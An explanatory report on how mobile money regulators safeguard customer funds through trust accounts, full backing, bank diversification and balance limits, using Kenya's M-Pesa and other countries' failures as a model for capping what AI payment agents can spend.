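# Mobile money safeguarding and balance limits as a model for capping what AI payment agents can spend

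## How mobile money works and what an AI payment agent is

Mobile money is a payment service tied to a phone number instead of a bank account. A customer gives cash to a shopkeeper and receives the same amount as a balance on the phone, which they can send to another phone, use to pay a bill or turn back into cash at another shop. The GSMA, the trade body of the mobile phone operators, counts a service as mobile money only if people without bank accounts can use it and if it has a network of such shops outside bank branches and cash machines. A bank's own phone app does not qualify. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), the GSMA's annual survey, put the number of registered accounts in 2025 at 2.3 billion, of which 593 million were active in a given month. About $2.1 trillion moved through them that year, roughly two thirds of it in Africa. The industry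 took 20 years to reach $1 trillion a year and another four to reach $2 trillion.

Many mobile money providers are phone companies or their subsidiaries, not banks, so regulators have had to decide how these firms may hold the public's money and how much each customer may keep and send. Similar decisions are needed for AI payment agents, which are programs built on an AI model that can start payments for someone without that person approving each one. These decisions include who holds the money an agent spends and how much it can spend before a person reviews its spending.

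In mobile money, an "agent" is the shopkeeper who swaps cash for electronic balances on the firm's behalf, while in AI it is software. *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance's record of a discussion, notes that the AI term has no single agreed definition and covers very different degrees of autonomy and kinds of ownership. It is safest to always call the shopkeeper a "cash agent" and the software an "AI agent".

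### Following 1,000 shillings

Kenya's M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom runs, is the best-known mobile money service and a convenient example. Safaricom is the issuer. An issuer creates e-money, which is electronically stored value, sells it for ordinary money at face value, and must buy it back at the same price. Account holders are called subscribers.

Suppose a woman in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 shillings (about $13 at the exchange rate of M-Pesa's first years) to her brother in Kisumu. The transaction really begins before she reaches the shop. The cash agent near her home has already paid money of its own, say 20,000 shillings, into the bank account behind the service, and has received 20,000 in e-money on its phone. A cash agent in Kisumu has done the same. If nobody else used the service, the bank would now hold 40,000 shillings. This pool of real money behind all the e-money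 outstanding is the float. (People in the trade also say "float" for a cash agent's own stock of e-money, which is a different thing.)

The woman hands over 1,000 shillings in notes. The Nairobi cash agent puts them in the till and sends 1,000 of its own e-money to her account. Her notes stay in the shop for now rather than going to the bank, and money that the cash agent paid in earlier backs her new balance. The issuer owed the cash agent 20,000 shillings before the deposit, and now owes the cash agent 19,000 and the woman 1,000.

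She then picks her brother's number from a menu on her phone and enters her PIN. The issuer lowers her balance by 1,000 and raises his, so that it owes him what it owed her. In Kisumu he sends the 1,000 to the second cash agent, which gives him notes from its own till. He has his cash, and the issuer's debt has passed to the shop that paid him. Leaving fees aside, the issuer's books look like this:

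| What the issuer owes, in shillings | Nairobi cash agent | Sender | Brother | Kisumu cash agent | Total owed | Float at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she arrives | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| After she pays in cash | 19,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| After the transfer | 19,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| After he withdraws | 19,000 | 0 | 0 | 21,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

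The float changes only when somebody buys e-money from the issuer or sells it back. This happened regularly in Kenya because money tended to flow from the towns to the countryside, leaving city shops short of e-money and rural shops short of notes. *M-PESA* (Hughes and Lonie, 2007), an account by two of the people who built the service, describes how a cash agent that ran out of e-money during the trial had to deposit cash in the M-Pesa bank account. The deposit could take several days to clear, and until it did, the shop could not serve customers properly. No one lent the cash agent e-money in the meantime, which made it the first participant in the system that could spend only what it had already paid in.

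*Mobile Money* (Jack and Suri, 2011) describes a tariff under which deposits were free, the sender paid a flat fee of about 40 US cents, and the recipient paid a withdrawal fee of about $1 on $100.

The issuer owes money to each holder of e-money, and the bank owes money to whoever owns the account where the float is kept. In many countries that is a trust account, in which trustees hold customers' money separately from the issuer's own. VoxDev's *Mobile Money* suggests thinking of each subscriber as having rights over a small share of it. With M-Pesa, customers' money goes to a separate M-Pesa Holding Company and Safaricom itself never receives it, according to Greenacre (2020) in *New Thinking for Institutional Distress of Mobile Money Firms*. The bank has one large pooled deposit on its books and no accounts in the names of individual customers.

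### Why the issuer is not a bank

To a subscriber, mobile money looks much like banking, since she can deposit, store, send and withdraw money. It differs in what the firm may do with the money it holds. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only part on hand, which works because depositors seldom all want their money on the same day. If they do, the central bank can lend to the bank as lender of last resort, and deposit insurance may repay small savers.

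A non-bank issuer normally may not lend the float or spend it on its own business, and regulators generally require it to keep a shilling in bank deposits or similarly liquid assets for every shilling of e-money. CGAP, a research group that works on financial services for the poor, says issuers need less oversight than banks because they store customers' funds rather than extend credit from them. Greenacre calls the customer's balance a "shadow" deposit, because it does roughly what a bank deposit does but without the emergency tools that governments keep for banks. However, some countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, have extended a form of deposit insurance to mobile money. Many services now also offer small loans, but where lending the float is banned, the money for those loans has to come from elsewhere.

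Hughes and Lonie give a second reason for full backing, from the designers' point of view. If the issuer credited the woman with 1,000 shillings without holding the money to match, it would have created currency. With full backing, every subscriber could in principle cash out on the same day, as long as the bank holding the float can pay.

### How M-Pesa began

M-Pesa began as a way to repay small loans by phone. Vodafone, Safaricom's British parent, won nearly £1 million from a UK government development fund and matched it. It began a trial in October 2005, with close to 500 borrowers making repayments through eight shops. Some borrowers soon used the service to pay one another for goods, some of the larger businesses stored their takings overnight, and people sent value to relatives up country. Vodafone and Safaricom dropped the loan repayments and built the public service around sending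 money home.

Neither company had a banking licence, and Kenya had no law on e-money. *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), an Alliance for Financial Inclusion case study written with the Central Bank of Kenya's help, describes how the central bank handled this. Safaricom approached the bank in August 2006, and in January 2007 the bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa would not be banking business under Kenyan law. Customers would control their e-money at all times, and cash agents would pay in advance, so nobody would take on credit risk. The customers' money would sit in a pooled trust account, where Safaricom could not lend it or use it to fund itself, and neither Safaricom nor the customers would earn interest on it.

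That left the central bank without clear authority over the service. The bank let it go ahead, issuing a short "letter of no objection" in February 2007. The conditions were broad: protect customers against fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, keep records for the authorities, and obey existing law. M-Pesa opened to the public the next month. By November 2008 it had 4.5 million active customers, and the banks were complaining of unequal treatment. In December the finance minister called for an audit, saying he did not know whether M-Pesa would "end up well". The central bank defended its decision in a newspaper statement in January 2009. Specific regulations came only in 2014.

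It is unclear how tightly the early arrangement restricted Safaricom. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion reports that any withdrawal from the trust account required authorisation. Jack and Suri, writing a year later, describe accounts much like ordinary current accounts, with no restrictions on Safaricom's access to the funds. Both descriptions could be true if the trust's documents required authorisation but the bank did not. Either way, M-Pesa's customers relied on contracts and central bank oversight for protection during its first seven years, when there was no e-money regulation.

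### An AI agent buys the groceries

In the Nairobi example a person chose the amount, picked the recipient and typed the PIN. An AI agent takes over those steps. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund, describes systems that interpret an objective, plan several steps towards it and use digital services to carry them out. Payment then begins with the software's decision rather than an explicit human instruction. In April 2026 Davidovic and Tourpe judged adoption to be at an early stage. In October, PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reported that an AI agent can fill a grocery cart and pay for it if the retailer gives it access.

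Imagine, then, that a man tells his shopping assistant to order the week's groceries, spend no more than 5,000 shillings and have them delivered on Thursday. The software searches a supermarket's site, finds that the usual rice is out of stock, picks another brand, chooses a delivery slot and pays. He sees the receipt afterwards. Four parties stood behind that payment, and people often run them together:

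- The model is the trained AI system that reads the request and the web pages and produces the next step, such as "add this item" or "pay now". It has no money and no legal standing.
- The operator is the firm or person that runs the model inside a working program, connects it to shops and payment services, and stores the passwords or keys that let it pay.
- The principal is the person or organisation whose money the AI agent spends, here the man who wants groceries.
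- The payment provider holds the principal's money or extends the credit, receives the payment request and decides whether to carry it out.

One company can fill several of these roles, and a principal with the technical skill can also be the operator. The chain of debts is the same as before. If the man keeps a prepaid balance, the payment provider owes him that balance. When the payment goes through, the provider owes up to 5,000 shillings of it to the supermarket instead. The AI agent is not part of this chain. Unlike a cash agent, which risks its own money in every exchange, it risks only its principal's money.

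Ordinary payment systems also rely on the same instruction producing the same result. But *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England staff blog, points out that an AI agent may word a request differently each time, try another route to its goal or retry a transaction in unexpected ways. If the supermarket's page freezes at the last step, the assistant may pay again or order the same goods from a different shop. Either can happen without a thief or a fault at the payment provider, and each payment may look proper on its own.

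The payments industry has so far put much of its effort into identifying AI agents. In *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026), an executive of the Chinese payments group Ant lists what a financial firm needs to find out about an AI agent: who it is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it. The answers identify an operator and a principal, but do not specify how much the agent can spend.

### Is the money there, and how much of it can move?

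Mobile money rules fall into two groups. Safeguarding rules restrict the firm that issues the money. It must keep customers' funds fully backed and separate from its own, and it may not use them, so a balance of 1,000 on a phone is matched by 1,000 at the bank. Balance and flow limits restrict whoever spends the money. A balance limit caps how much an account may hold at any moment (50,000 shillings for an M-Pesa subscriber in 2007), and a flow limit caps how much it may move in one payment, a day or a month.

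If the issuer had invested the float in phone masts, an example Greenacre uses, the woman in Nairobi would still see 1,000 shillings on her screen but might be unable to turn them into cash, however careful she had been with her PIN. If instead the float is intact but a thief has her PIN, the thief can send away all 1,000 shillings, and sound safeguarding only ensures that the money is there to cover the transfer. An AI agent that buys the groceries twice by mistake creates the same problem. Even with a flawless trust account, only a limit on the account or an empty balance would stop the second order.

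The two groups of rules overlap at one point. Greenacre observes that a cap on what people may store also reduces what they can lose if the issuer fails, so a balance limit gives some protection against the issuer as well as the spender. Safeguarding, however, does not limit how much an account holder, or software acting for one, may send.

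## Setting up the trust account and keeping it fully backed

Kenya and Tanzania both require non-bank issuers to put their customers' money in a trust. The trustees hold legal title to the money, but the law requires them to use it only for the beneficiaries, who are the customers.

Kenya's custody rules are in *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (Kenya Gazette, 2014), and Tanzania's are in the Electronic Money Regulations 2015. Kenya's parliament has amended the parent Act several times, most recently in November 2025 through a law on virtual assets, according to the version history in Kenya Law's *National Payment System Act* (2011). The central bank relied on regulation 10 of the 2014 Regulations to close down the payment firm PayU when it left the country, according to a notice quoted in Business Quest's *Revocation of PAYU Kenya Limited Authorisation*. A draft National Payment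 System Bill, open for comment until 9 October 2026, would repeal the Act, as Polity's *Kenya National Payment System Bill, 2026 proposes comprehensive overhaul* (2026) explains. In Tanzania, the law firm KG Partners cites the 2015 Regulations as the basis for licensing non-bank issuers under the 2023 edition of the country's Act.

### Creating the trust and vetting the trustees

A Kenyan applicant must name its trustees before it takes money from the public. It must also show core capital of at least 20 million Kenyan shillings (KES), which is shareholders' money and separate from the float. This capital is one source the issuer can use to cover a shortfall in the float. The minimum is the same whatever the size of the float. The 2026 Bill would raise it to KES 250 million, according to allAfrica's *Bill Proposes Sh250mn Minimum Capital for E-Money Issuers* (2026).

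The central bank assesses and approves each trustee. If the trustee is a company, the central bank assesses its directors and senior managers. The criteria include professional competence, honesty, past offences involving fraud and any bankruptcy. The form requires details of the person's bankers over the last five years, their borrowings and three referees.

The 2014 Regulations call for a "broad-based" board of trustees but do not require its members to be independent of the issuer. Trustees may have to refuse the issuer's requests, which is hard for its own employees to do. GSMA's *Tanzania Enabling Mobile Money Policies* (2014) describes trustee holding companies with independent directors in Tanzania. In Uganda, the issuer appoints the trustee with the central bank's approval, under the definitions in the Uganda Gazette (2021).

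The issuer and trustees then need a trust deed, the document that sets the terms on which the trustees hold the money. In Kenya it must cover:

- how the trustees will hold and invest the fund, and what happens to the income;
- how trustees are nominated, what their duties are and how far they are liable;
- the rights of the beneficiaries, and how to settle disputes;
- what happens to dormant accounts and the accounts of people who have died;
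- how the trust can end, and who deals with the money afterwards.

The central bank must approve any later change to the deed, so an issuer cannot quietly loosen the terms once customers have paid in. The central bank can also remove a trustee or fine one up to KES 1 million. Under the regulation on revoked and suspended licences, trustees face a much heavier sanction, because any shortfall in the fund "shall be recoverable directly from each Trustee". The placement of this rule makes it uncertain whether it also covers a shortfall at an issuer that is still trading. Recovery is also limited to what the trustees can pay. A 5% shortfall on a float of KES 400 million is KES 20 million, more than most individuals could pay.

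The central bank may exempt a "small e-money issuer" from the trust, the full-backing rule and the duty to redeem at par, but not from the ban on lending. To qualify, a company must owe its e-money holders no more than KES 100 million, limit single payments to KES 20,000 and issue e-money that only firms in its own group accept. Anyone evaluating a wallet for an AI agent should therefore check which kind of registration the issuer has, because e-money is not always backed by a trust.

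### Receiving money and issuing e-money

Once the trust has a bank account, money and e-money have to move in the right order. Suppose a cash agent wants KES 20,000 of e-money:

1. The cash agent pays KES 20,000 into the trust account.
2. The bank confirms that the money has arrived.
3. The issuer creates KES 20,000 of e-money and credits it to the cash agent.

If the issuer does the third step first, it owes money that nobody has yet paid in. Kenya's definition of e-money rules this out, since it covers only value "issued against receipt of currency". For redemption, the order is reversed, and the issuer cancels the e-money before the trust pays out the same number of shillings. Paying first would leave the issuer owing more than the trust held until somebody updated the ledger.

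The issuer must redeem customers' balances at par, so it cannot pass its own losses on to them by paying 95 shillings for every 100. Kenya makes this duty subject to the terms of the customer agreement.

The issuer must also keep a register of each customer's identity and e-money balance. The trust has to match the total of these balances. A mistake in the register therefore does as much harm as a mistake at the bank, because leaving out a group of accounts can hide a shortfall in the trust.

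### What the issuer may not do with the money

The issuer may not mix the float with anyone else's funds. If an account held 100 million shillings of customers' money and 30 million of the issuer's, and the issuer took out 50 million to pay suppliers, at least 20 million of the customers' money would be gone, but nobody could tell from the bank balance alone. If the issuer then failed, customers and creditors might spend years arguing over who owned the remaining 80 million. When the float has its own account, any payment to a supplier can be seen to be a breach on the day it happens. The Kenyan ban covers the funds of anyone other than the payers and payees, so the trustees may not add their own money either.

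A second ban stops the issuer from transferring the float to its operating account, even as a short loan to cover payroll. The issuer can still collect its fees. When a subscriber pays a fee of 30 shillings, the issuer deducts it from her balance and so owes customers 30 shillings less. It can withdraw that amount from the trust only after it has recorded the deduction in its ledger.

The issuer may not lend the money, because Regulation 45 forbids any non-bank issuer from lending or investing beyond what the Regulations require. Even if a borrower repays the loan, repayment will take months, while any customer may ask for cash today. Ngugi (2026), in *New Bill Could Let M-Pesa and Airtel Money Invest Customer Funds*, makes the same contrast with ordinary banking.

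The 2014 Regulations already let the trust buy Kenyan government securities, which amounts to lending to the state, so some headlines about the 2026 Bill are misleading. According to Business Daily's *M-Pesa, Airtel Money can invest customer deposits under new Bill*, the Bill would let providers "keep investing" in such securities and in interest-bearing accounts. The trust would still have to cover everything customers can claim. Bonds are less convenient than a bank balance because their price falls when interest rates rise and the trustees may need a day or more to sell them. The Regulations require money to be available to customers at all times but give no method for valuing securities, so a careful deed would set one and require enough money in current accounts to meet a heavy day of withdrawals.

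### A shortfall and its repair

In Kenya, the trust's balances must never be less than what the issuer owes its customers. The Regulations do not specify how often the issuer must check this. Because customers pay one another at all hours, monthly checks cannot show that the trust was always fully backed, so it makes sense to reconcile the bank's own statement with the full customer register at least daily.

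Suppose an issuer closes its books one evening owing subscribers KES 310 million, merchants 50 million and cash agents 40 million, which makes 400 million. The trust's banks report 398 million. The staff trace the missing 2 million to three causes:

- The issuer credited a cash agent with 1.2 million on the strength of a deposit slip, but the deposit has not cleared.
- A bank took 500,000 in charges out of the trust account.
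- A software fault credited 300,000 of e-money twice.

The first item counts as a shortfall even though the money should arrive in the morning, because the issuer has already created the e-money, the cash agent can already sell it, and the deposit might never clear. The issuer should therefore pay in the full 2 million from its own funds that evening and sort out the causes afterwards. The next day the deposit clears and the staff reverse 200,000 of the duplicated e-money, but the recipients have already spent the other 100,000.

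| KES million | Owed to customers | Held in trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close of business | 400.0 | 398.0 | −2.0 |
| Issuer pays in 2.0 of its own money | 400.0 | 400.0 | 0.0 |
| Delayed deposit clears | 400.0 | 401.2 | +1.2 |
| Staff reverse 0.2 of duplicated e-money | 399.8 | 401.2 | +1.4 |

The issuer has put in 2 million, and the trust now holds 1.4 million more than it needs. The issuer's real loss is the 600,000 difference, made up of the bank charges and the e-money it could not recover.

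Getting the 1.4 million back is difficult because the Regulations forbid transfers from the trust to the issuer's operating account and contain no procedure for returning a surplus. They also don't provide for the issuer to keep a permanent buffer of its own money in the trust. A buffer would be the easiest way to avoid small shortfalls but, read literally, the ban on mixing funds prohibits it. An issuer should settle both points in the trust deed, for instance by requiring two trustees to approve a refund after a clean reconciliation. Otherwise its staff have a reason to delay covering a shortfall, since the issuer may not get the money back.

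### Reports and audits

The central bank and independent auditors check this work. Within ten days of the end of each month, the issuer sends the central bank a return stating the value of the trust account and the amount and percentage held at each bank. Within three months of the end of the year, it submits audited accounts, with separate statements for the company and the trust, and an independent audit of its system security. It must keep records of every transfer for seven years. The central bank can inspect the trust's books at any time, order an audit, or widen the scope of one already under way.

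The monthly form, as printed in the Kenya Gazette, requires an issuer to report how much the trust holds but has no line for the total e-money outstanding. A supervisor who reads that the trust holds KES 398 million cannot tell from the form whether it should hold 398 million or 400 million. Small issuers do have to report the amount outstanding under their monthly rules, and the central bank can demand the figure from a large issuer under its general powers. A similar return for AI agents' wallets should show the two totals side by side.

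### Spreading the float over banks

A fully backed trust still depends on the banks that hold its money, so Kenya limits how much any one bank can hold. A trust of less than KES 100 million may keep all its money in one "strong rated" bank, a term the Regulations don't define. Above KES 100 million, no bank may hold more than 25% of the total, and the trust must use at least two.

Two banks capped at 25% each can hold only half the trust's money. The rest has to go into more banks or into government securities, so the two-bank minimum is enough only if at least half the money is in securities. This assumes that the "total amount in trust account" includes the securities, because otherwise two banks could never be enough.

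| Share of the trust in government securities | Fewest banks for the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 2, because of the two-bank minimum |

Using exactly four banks is legal but hard to maintain. Suppose a trust holds KES 400 million, with 100 million in each bank, and cash agents redeem 40 million through the first bank during the day. The trust shrinks to 360 million, so the 100 million in each of the other three banks is now 27.8% of the total. All three are over the limit even though they received no deposits. The trustees then have to move 10 million from each of them to the first bank, which brings all four to 90 million.

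The same thing happens after any uneven movement, because four shares that add up to 100% can all stay at or below 25% only if they are equal. Using five banks solves the problem. If each starts with 80 million, cash agents could empty one before the others reached 25%. Putting part of the money in securities has a similar effect, but that part takes longer to access.

Because of the threshold, an issuer with KES 99 million in its trust can keep it all with one bank, but at KES 101 million it may keep only 25.25 million there. A growing issuer has to open accounts at other banks before it reaches the threshold, since neither the banks nor the trustees can arrange them overnight. Tanzania's central bank included a 25% ceiling in draft rules in 2012, according to GSMA. How well the ceiling protects customers when a bank closes depends on deposit insurance and on how quickly the trust can reach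 the rest of its money.

### Who gets the interest

At 8% a year, a float of KES 100 billion would earn KES 8 billion. Countries have made very different choices about who receives this money, though they generally agree that the issuer should not simply keep it.

Kenya directs the income to public purposes. The 2014 Regulations list two uses, one "in accordance with Trust legislation and in consultation with the Bank" and the other a donation to a public charity. No "and" or "or" joins the two, so it is unclear whether the trustees can choose. The Regulations do not name customers as recipients, and a separate rule bars the issuer from earning interest or any other financial return from customers. Ngugi reports that the 2026 Bill would also direct the income to approved public or charitable uses.

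Patrick Njoroge, a former governor of Kenya's central bank, has proposed that providers make "bonus payouts" to wallet holders from the trust's income after deducting its running costs, according to allAfrica's *Ex-CBK Governor Njoroge Wants Mobile Money Firms to Share Trust Fund Income* (2026). If those costs took half a billion of the 8 billion above, a subscriber with an average balance of 1,000 shillings would receive 75 shillings a year.

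Tanzania already requires issuers to use the interest for customers' benefit, though the best-known payout came before the 2015 Regulations. In 2014 Tigo Pesa, a mobile money service that now trades as Mixx by Yas, announced that it would distribute about 14.25 billion Tanzanian shillings (roughly $8.7 million) in interest that had built up in its trust account over several years. This averaged around $2.50 for each of its roughly 3.5 million users. Tigo Pesa then moved to quarterly payments. Ghana's central bank went further in its 2015 guidelines, telling issuers to pass on at least 80% of the interest on the float, after the costs of administering it.

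The argument for paying the trust account's income to customers is simple, since the money is theirs and in an ordinary trust the income would be too. But the amounts are tiny for most people, the issuer has to track average balances to divide the income fairly, and e-money that pays interest resembles a savings account without a savings bank's supervision. Giving the income to charity avoids those complications but in effect taxes people with small balances to fund causes they did not choose.

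For safety, it matters most that the issuer does not profit from investing the money. Customers or a charity receive the gain if a risky investment does well, but the issuer has to cover the loss if it does badly, so it has a strong reason to prefer the safest bank and the shortest-term government bill. Letting the issuer keep even a fifth of the income, as Ghana allows, weakens that incentive a little, but it also gives the issuer a reason to negotiate a decent rate.

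### Countries without trusts

The trust comes from English law, and many civil-law countries do not have it. There, an issuer that opens an account labelled "customer funds" may still be the account's only legal owner. Its customers would have a contractual claim on the issuer, so they would rank alongside its landlord and suppliers if it went bankrupt. Lawmakers in these countries need another way to keep the money out of the issuer's estate.

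One method is a statute that requires the issuer to keep the float in a designated account and bars the issuer's creditors from claiming it. The eight countries of the West African Economic and Monetary Union use designated accounts, and European Union law requires member states to shield segregated e-money funds from other creditors. This can protect customers as well as a trust does, but there may be no independent trustee who must approve withdrawals, so customers rely more on the bank and the supervisor.

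Peru uses the *fideicomiso*, a contract found across Latin America. One party transfers assets to a fiduciary, usually a financial firm, which manages them for a stated purpose. The assets form a separate estate. For the customer, this is very close to a trust, and the fiduciary does the trustees' job.

European law also lets an issuer buy an insurance policy or bank guarantee that pays customers if it cannot, instead of setting the money aside. The insurer or bank must not belong to the issuer's own group. The issuer may then use the cash, so customers depend on the wording of the policy or guarantee and the financial health of its provider. Whatever the legal form, a useful way to compare wallets across countries is to ask whether the issuer's creditors can reach the money and whether the issuer can withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

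### Payments the trustees never see

Transfers between subscribers do not change the float, so when the woman in Nairobi sent her brother 1,000 shillings, the trustees saw no change and had nothing to approve.

Suppose the shopping assistant orders the same 5,000 shillings of groceries twice. The man's balance falls by 10,000 and the supermarket's rises by 10,000, so the issuer owes the same total as before. That night's reconciliation shows no gap, the trust's money is spread across banks as before, and the auditors will correctly find the accounts in order. If the supermarket cashes out, the trust must pay it the full 10,000.

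The man has limited recourse under the payment rules. In Kenya, a payer cannot revoke a transfer once the payee's provider has received the instruction, unless the payer's own provider finds sufficient grounds to reverse it under its dispute procedure. The provider is liable for payments made without the customer's knowledge, but its contract may exclude that liability if it can show that the customer was at fault or, "at first glance", that the legitimate customer gave the instruction. When an AI agent pays with its principal's own credentials, the record looks as if the principal gave the instruction. The man can ask the supermarket to take back the second delivery, or complain to the issuer within 15 days, but he has no claim against the trustees, who kept his money safe until it left his account.

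## Checking whether customers are repaid when an issuer or bank fails

A trust account matters most when the issuer or one of its banks fails. Greenacre describes three risks that customers then face. The issuer may not have enough cash available to pay them, other creditors may take part of the money owed to customers, or customers may be repaid in full only after years in court. A supervisor needs to check for each risk separately, because customers who are protected from one may still be badly exposed to another.

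### Ready money, other creditors and delay

An issuer with enough assets to repay every customer may still be unable to repay them on time if it cannot sell those assets quickly enough. Keeping the float in banks reduces this risk but does not remove it, because an issuer cannot pay customers while its bank is short of cash.

To check for this, a supervisor can list everything the trust holds, add up what it could turn into cash the same day, and compare that total with the heaviest day of withdrawals on record. The supervisor should then repeat the comparison without the largest bank. Suppose a trust holds KES 75 million in each of four banks and 100 million in government bonds, and customers have never withdrawn more than 60 million in a day. With one bank closed, the trust still has 225 million in cash, enough for almost four such days. However, withdrawals in calm times are a poor guide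 to withdrawals in a panic. When Uganda's government shut down mobile money for several days in 2016, many people lost confidence and took their money out.

Where customers rank in a bankruptcy determines how much other creditors can take. Customers who rank as ordinary unsecured creditors share what remains after secured and preferential creditors are paid. In 2020 Greenacre thought it unclear where mobile money customers would rank, but noted that customers of Mt Gox, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, had counted as unsecured creditors. In the seven island countries covered by the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Protecting Customer Funds in Mobile Money Schemes* (2025), secured creditors typically recover between 18.6 and 46.5 cents on the dollar, and unsecured creditors get less.

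This check is mostly legal. The supervisor should look for a trust deed in which the trustee declares that it holds the money for customers, and confirm that the country's insolvency law respects such a trust. The supervisor should also check several months of bank statements for signs that the issuer or trustee has mixed customers' money with other funds. Mixing can make the whole trust invalid, which would leave even the money still in the account unprotected. An issuer is most tempted to mix funds when it is short of cash, so a clean result from last year is weak evidence that the money is still kept separate.

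Customers would struggle to do this work themselves. Many live far apart in rural areas, and Greenacre cites a World Bank estimate that enforcing a contract in Kenya costs about 42% of the claim's value. He suggests giving a public body powers like those of the Charity Commission in England and Wales, which can freeze a charity's bank account or remove a trustee.

Delay is a risk because courts usually stop creditors from collecting while a bankruptcy is under way. The average Kenyan case takes 4.5 years, based on a standard example of a mid-sized hotel business, and Greenacre expects that one involving Safaricom could take much longer. The average in the Alliance's seven countries is 2.14 years. Customers who need their balance for rent or school fees suffer even if they eventually recover all of it, and so do the people they would have paid. A six-hour M-Pesa outage in December 2018 held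 up about 4 billion shillings of payments, based on an estimated 679 million shillings an hour.

The supervisor should find out who can order repayment before the bankruptcy ends, what event gives them that power, and whether that power overrides insolvency law. It would also help to run a drill in which the issuer hands over its list of customers and balances, and another firm tries to work out from the list alone whom to pay and how much.

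A customer can check much less than a supervisor can, but can see whether the issuer has a full licence and whether its terms name the trustee and the banks. Downloading statements regularly is also useful, as customers of Synapse, an American firm that failed, later found.

### Insurance for a pooled account

Deposit insurance has a ceiling for each depositor, and a pooled account normally counts as one depositor's money however many customers share it. Pass-through insurance treats each customer's share as a separate deposit. Only the bank, not the issuer, has to belong to the insurance scheme.

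Suppose a bank holds KES 100 million for an issuer's customers and then fails. The insurance ceiling is KES 100,000. The money belongs to 40,000 subscribers with KES 2,000 each and 50 businesses with KES 400,000 each.

| | Total balance, KES | Insurer pays without pass-through, KES | Insurer pays with pass-through, KES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 subscribers | 80,000,000 | 80,000 | 80,000,000 |
| 50 businesses | 20,000,000 | 20,000 | 5,000,000 |
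| Everyone | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 85,000,000 |

Without pass-through, the insurer makes a single payment of 100,000 shillings, and each subscriber's share is 2 shillings. With pass-through, every subscriber gets the full 2,000. The businesses get 100,000 each and must claim the remaining 15 million from the failed bank's estate. Greenacre notes that M-Pesa's customers were virtually uninsured against a bank failure in 2013, because their pooled deposit far exceeded the insurance limit of KSh 100,000.

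Spreading the float over several banks lets insurance cover more of customers' losses when one bank fails. If the trust had kept 25 million in each of four banks and only one had failed, each customer would have had a quarter of their balance there. A business with 400,000 shillings would have had exactly 100,000 at the failed bank, and the insurer would have covered all of it. This assumes that the insurer divides each customer's balance among the banks in proportion to the float each bank holds. The scheme's rules should state this in advance.

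The insurer can pay only if it knows who the customers are and what each one owned on the day the bank closed. The Alliance therefore recommends that countries legally recognise customers as the owners of the pooled money and require issuers to keep detailed records in real time. Many countries have no deposit insurance to extend to mobile money. Greenacre reported in 2020 that only 29 African countries had it. Pass-through insurance covers only bank failures, so the insurer owes customers nothing if the issuer fails but its banks stay open.

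### The Alliance's score for seven island countries

The Alliance published its study in November 2025, with Greenacre as lead author. The study covers the members of the Alliance's Pacific Islands group: Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga, Vanuatu and Seychelles, which is in the Indian Ocean. Each central bank filled in a questionnaire on how its rules protect customers if an issuer or a bank fails. Greenacre and the Alliance's staff compared the answers with a list of good practices and gave each country one point for every practice it had adopted. The list includes a basic trust, the use of several banks, rules for trustees, capital requirements, deposit insurance, daily reconciliation and a way of returning money quickly after a failure.

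The seven countries together scored 3 out of 10, against 9 for Kenya and Tanzania and 7 for Nigeria and Jamaica. All seven require issuers to keep customers' money in banks, but most do little beyond that:

- Only Seychelles requires issuers to use at least two institutions, so elsewhere the failure of one bank could lock up the whole float.
- Tonga and Vanuatu have no trust arrangements, and in Papua New Guinea the issuer acts as its own trustee.
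- Seychelles alone has a capital requirement specifically for mobile money, a flat 1 million rupees that does not rise with the size of the issuer.
- None of the seven has full pass-through insurance, though Solomon Islands has parts of it.
- Only Seychelles and Solomon Islands have rules for returning money early, and neither is clear about when they apply.
- No member has emergency powers to keep payments going if a large issuer collapses.

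The Alliance calls its score "indicative", and it is best read as a rough count of rules. The group has a single score, but its members differ widely. The study finds that Fiji's trust law fully meets its standard, while two other members have no trusts. The finding on Fiji is hard to interpret, because another part of the study says that issuers there typically keep customers' money in bank accounts in the issuers' own names. A practice also counts toward the score regardless of how well it works. The study lists Kenya and Tanzania among the countries that can return money quickly after a failure, but the Alliance adds that much about how they would do so is unclear.

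A country could therefore score well and still have issuers that ignore the rules. Three failures, in Uganda, Britain and the United States, show that whether customers are repaid depends heavily on what a firm does each day.

### MTN Uganda's suspense account

In 2012 thieves took money from a mobile money suspense account at the phone company MTN Uganda, a case on the Alliance's list of past failures. A suspense account is a ledger account for money whose owner is uncertain, such as a transfer to a wrong number or a deposit with no name attached. It attracts thieves because nobody is watching the balance. The customer may not know the money is there, and staff expect the total to change daily.

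The usual reconciliation, which compares the total an issuer owes with the money held in trust, can miss theft from a suspense account. Suppose an issuer owes KES 400 million, including 3 million in suspense, and the trust holds 400 million. An employee moves 1 million from suspense to a friend's account, and the friend cashes it out. The issuer now appears to owe 399 million and the trust holds 399 million, so the totals still match. The shortfall shows up only when the rightful owner asks for the money and the issuer has to restore the balance.

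For each item in suspense, staff should record why it is there and who might own it, and a second person should approve its release. Somebody outside the team should review items that have been there for more than a few days. An auditor can test these controls by choosing some released items and asking the recipients to show that the money was theirs.

### ipagoo and the missing trust

ipagoo was a British e-money firm that offered a payment card and an app for holding several currencies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates such firms, authorised it in May 2018, and it went into administration, a form of insolvency, in August 2019. It had received about €3.8 million, £236,000 and $266,000 from customers. UK rules required it to keep this money apart from its own and, if it still held the money at the end of the next business day, to place it in a designated account or in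 safe investments. Insurance or a guarantee was the alternative. The administrators could not establish whether ipagoo had safeguarded any of it.

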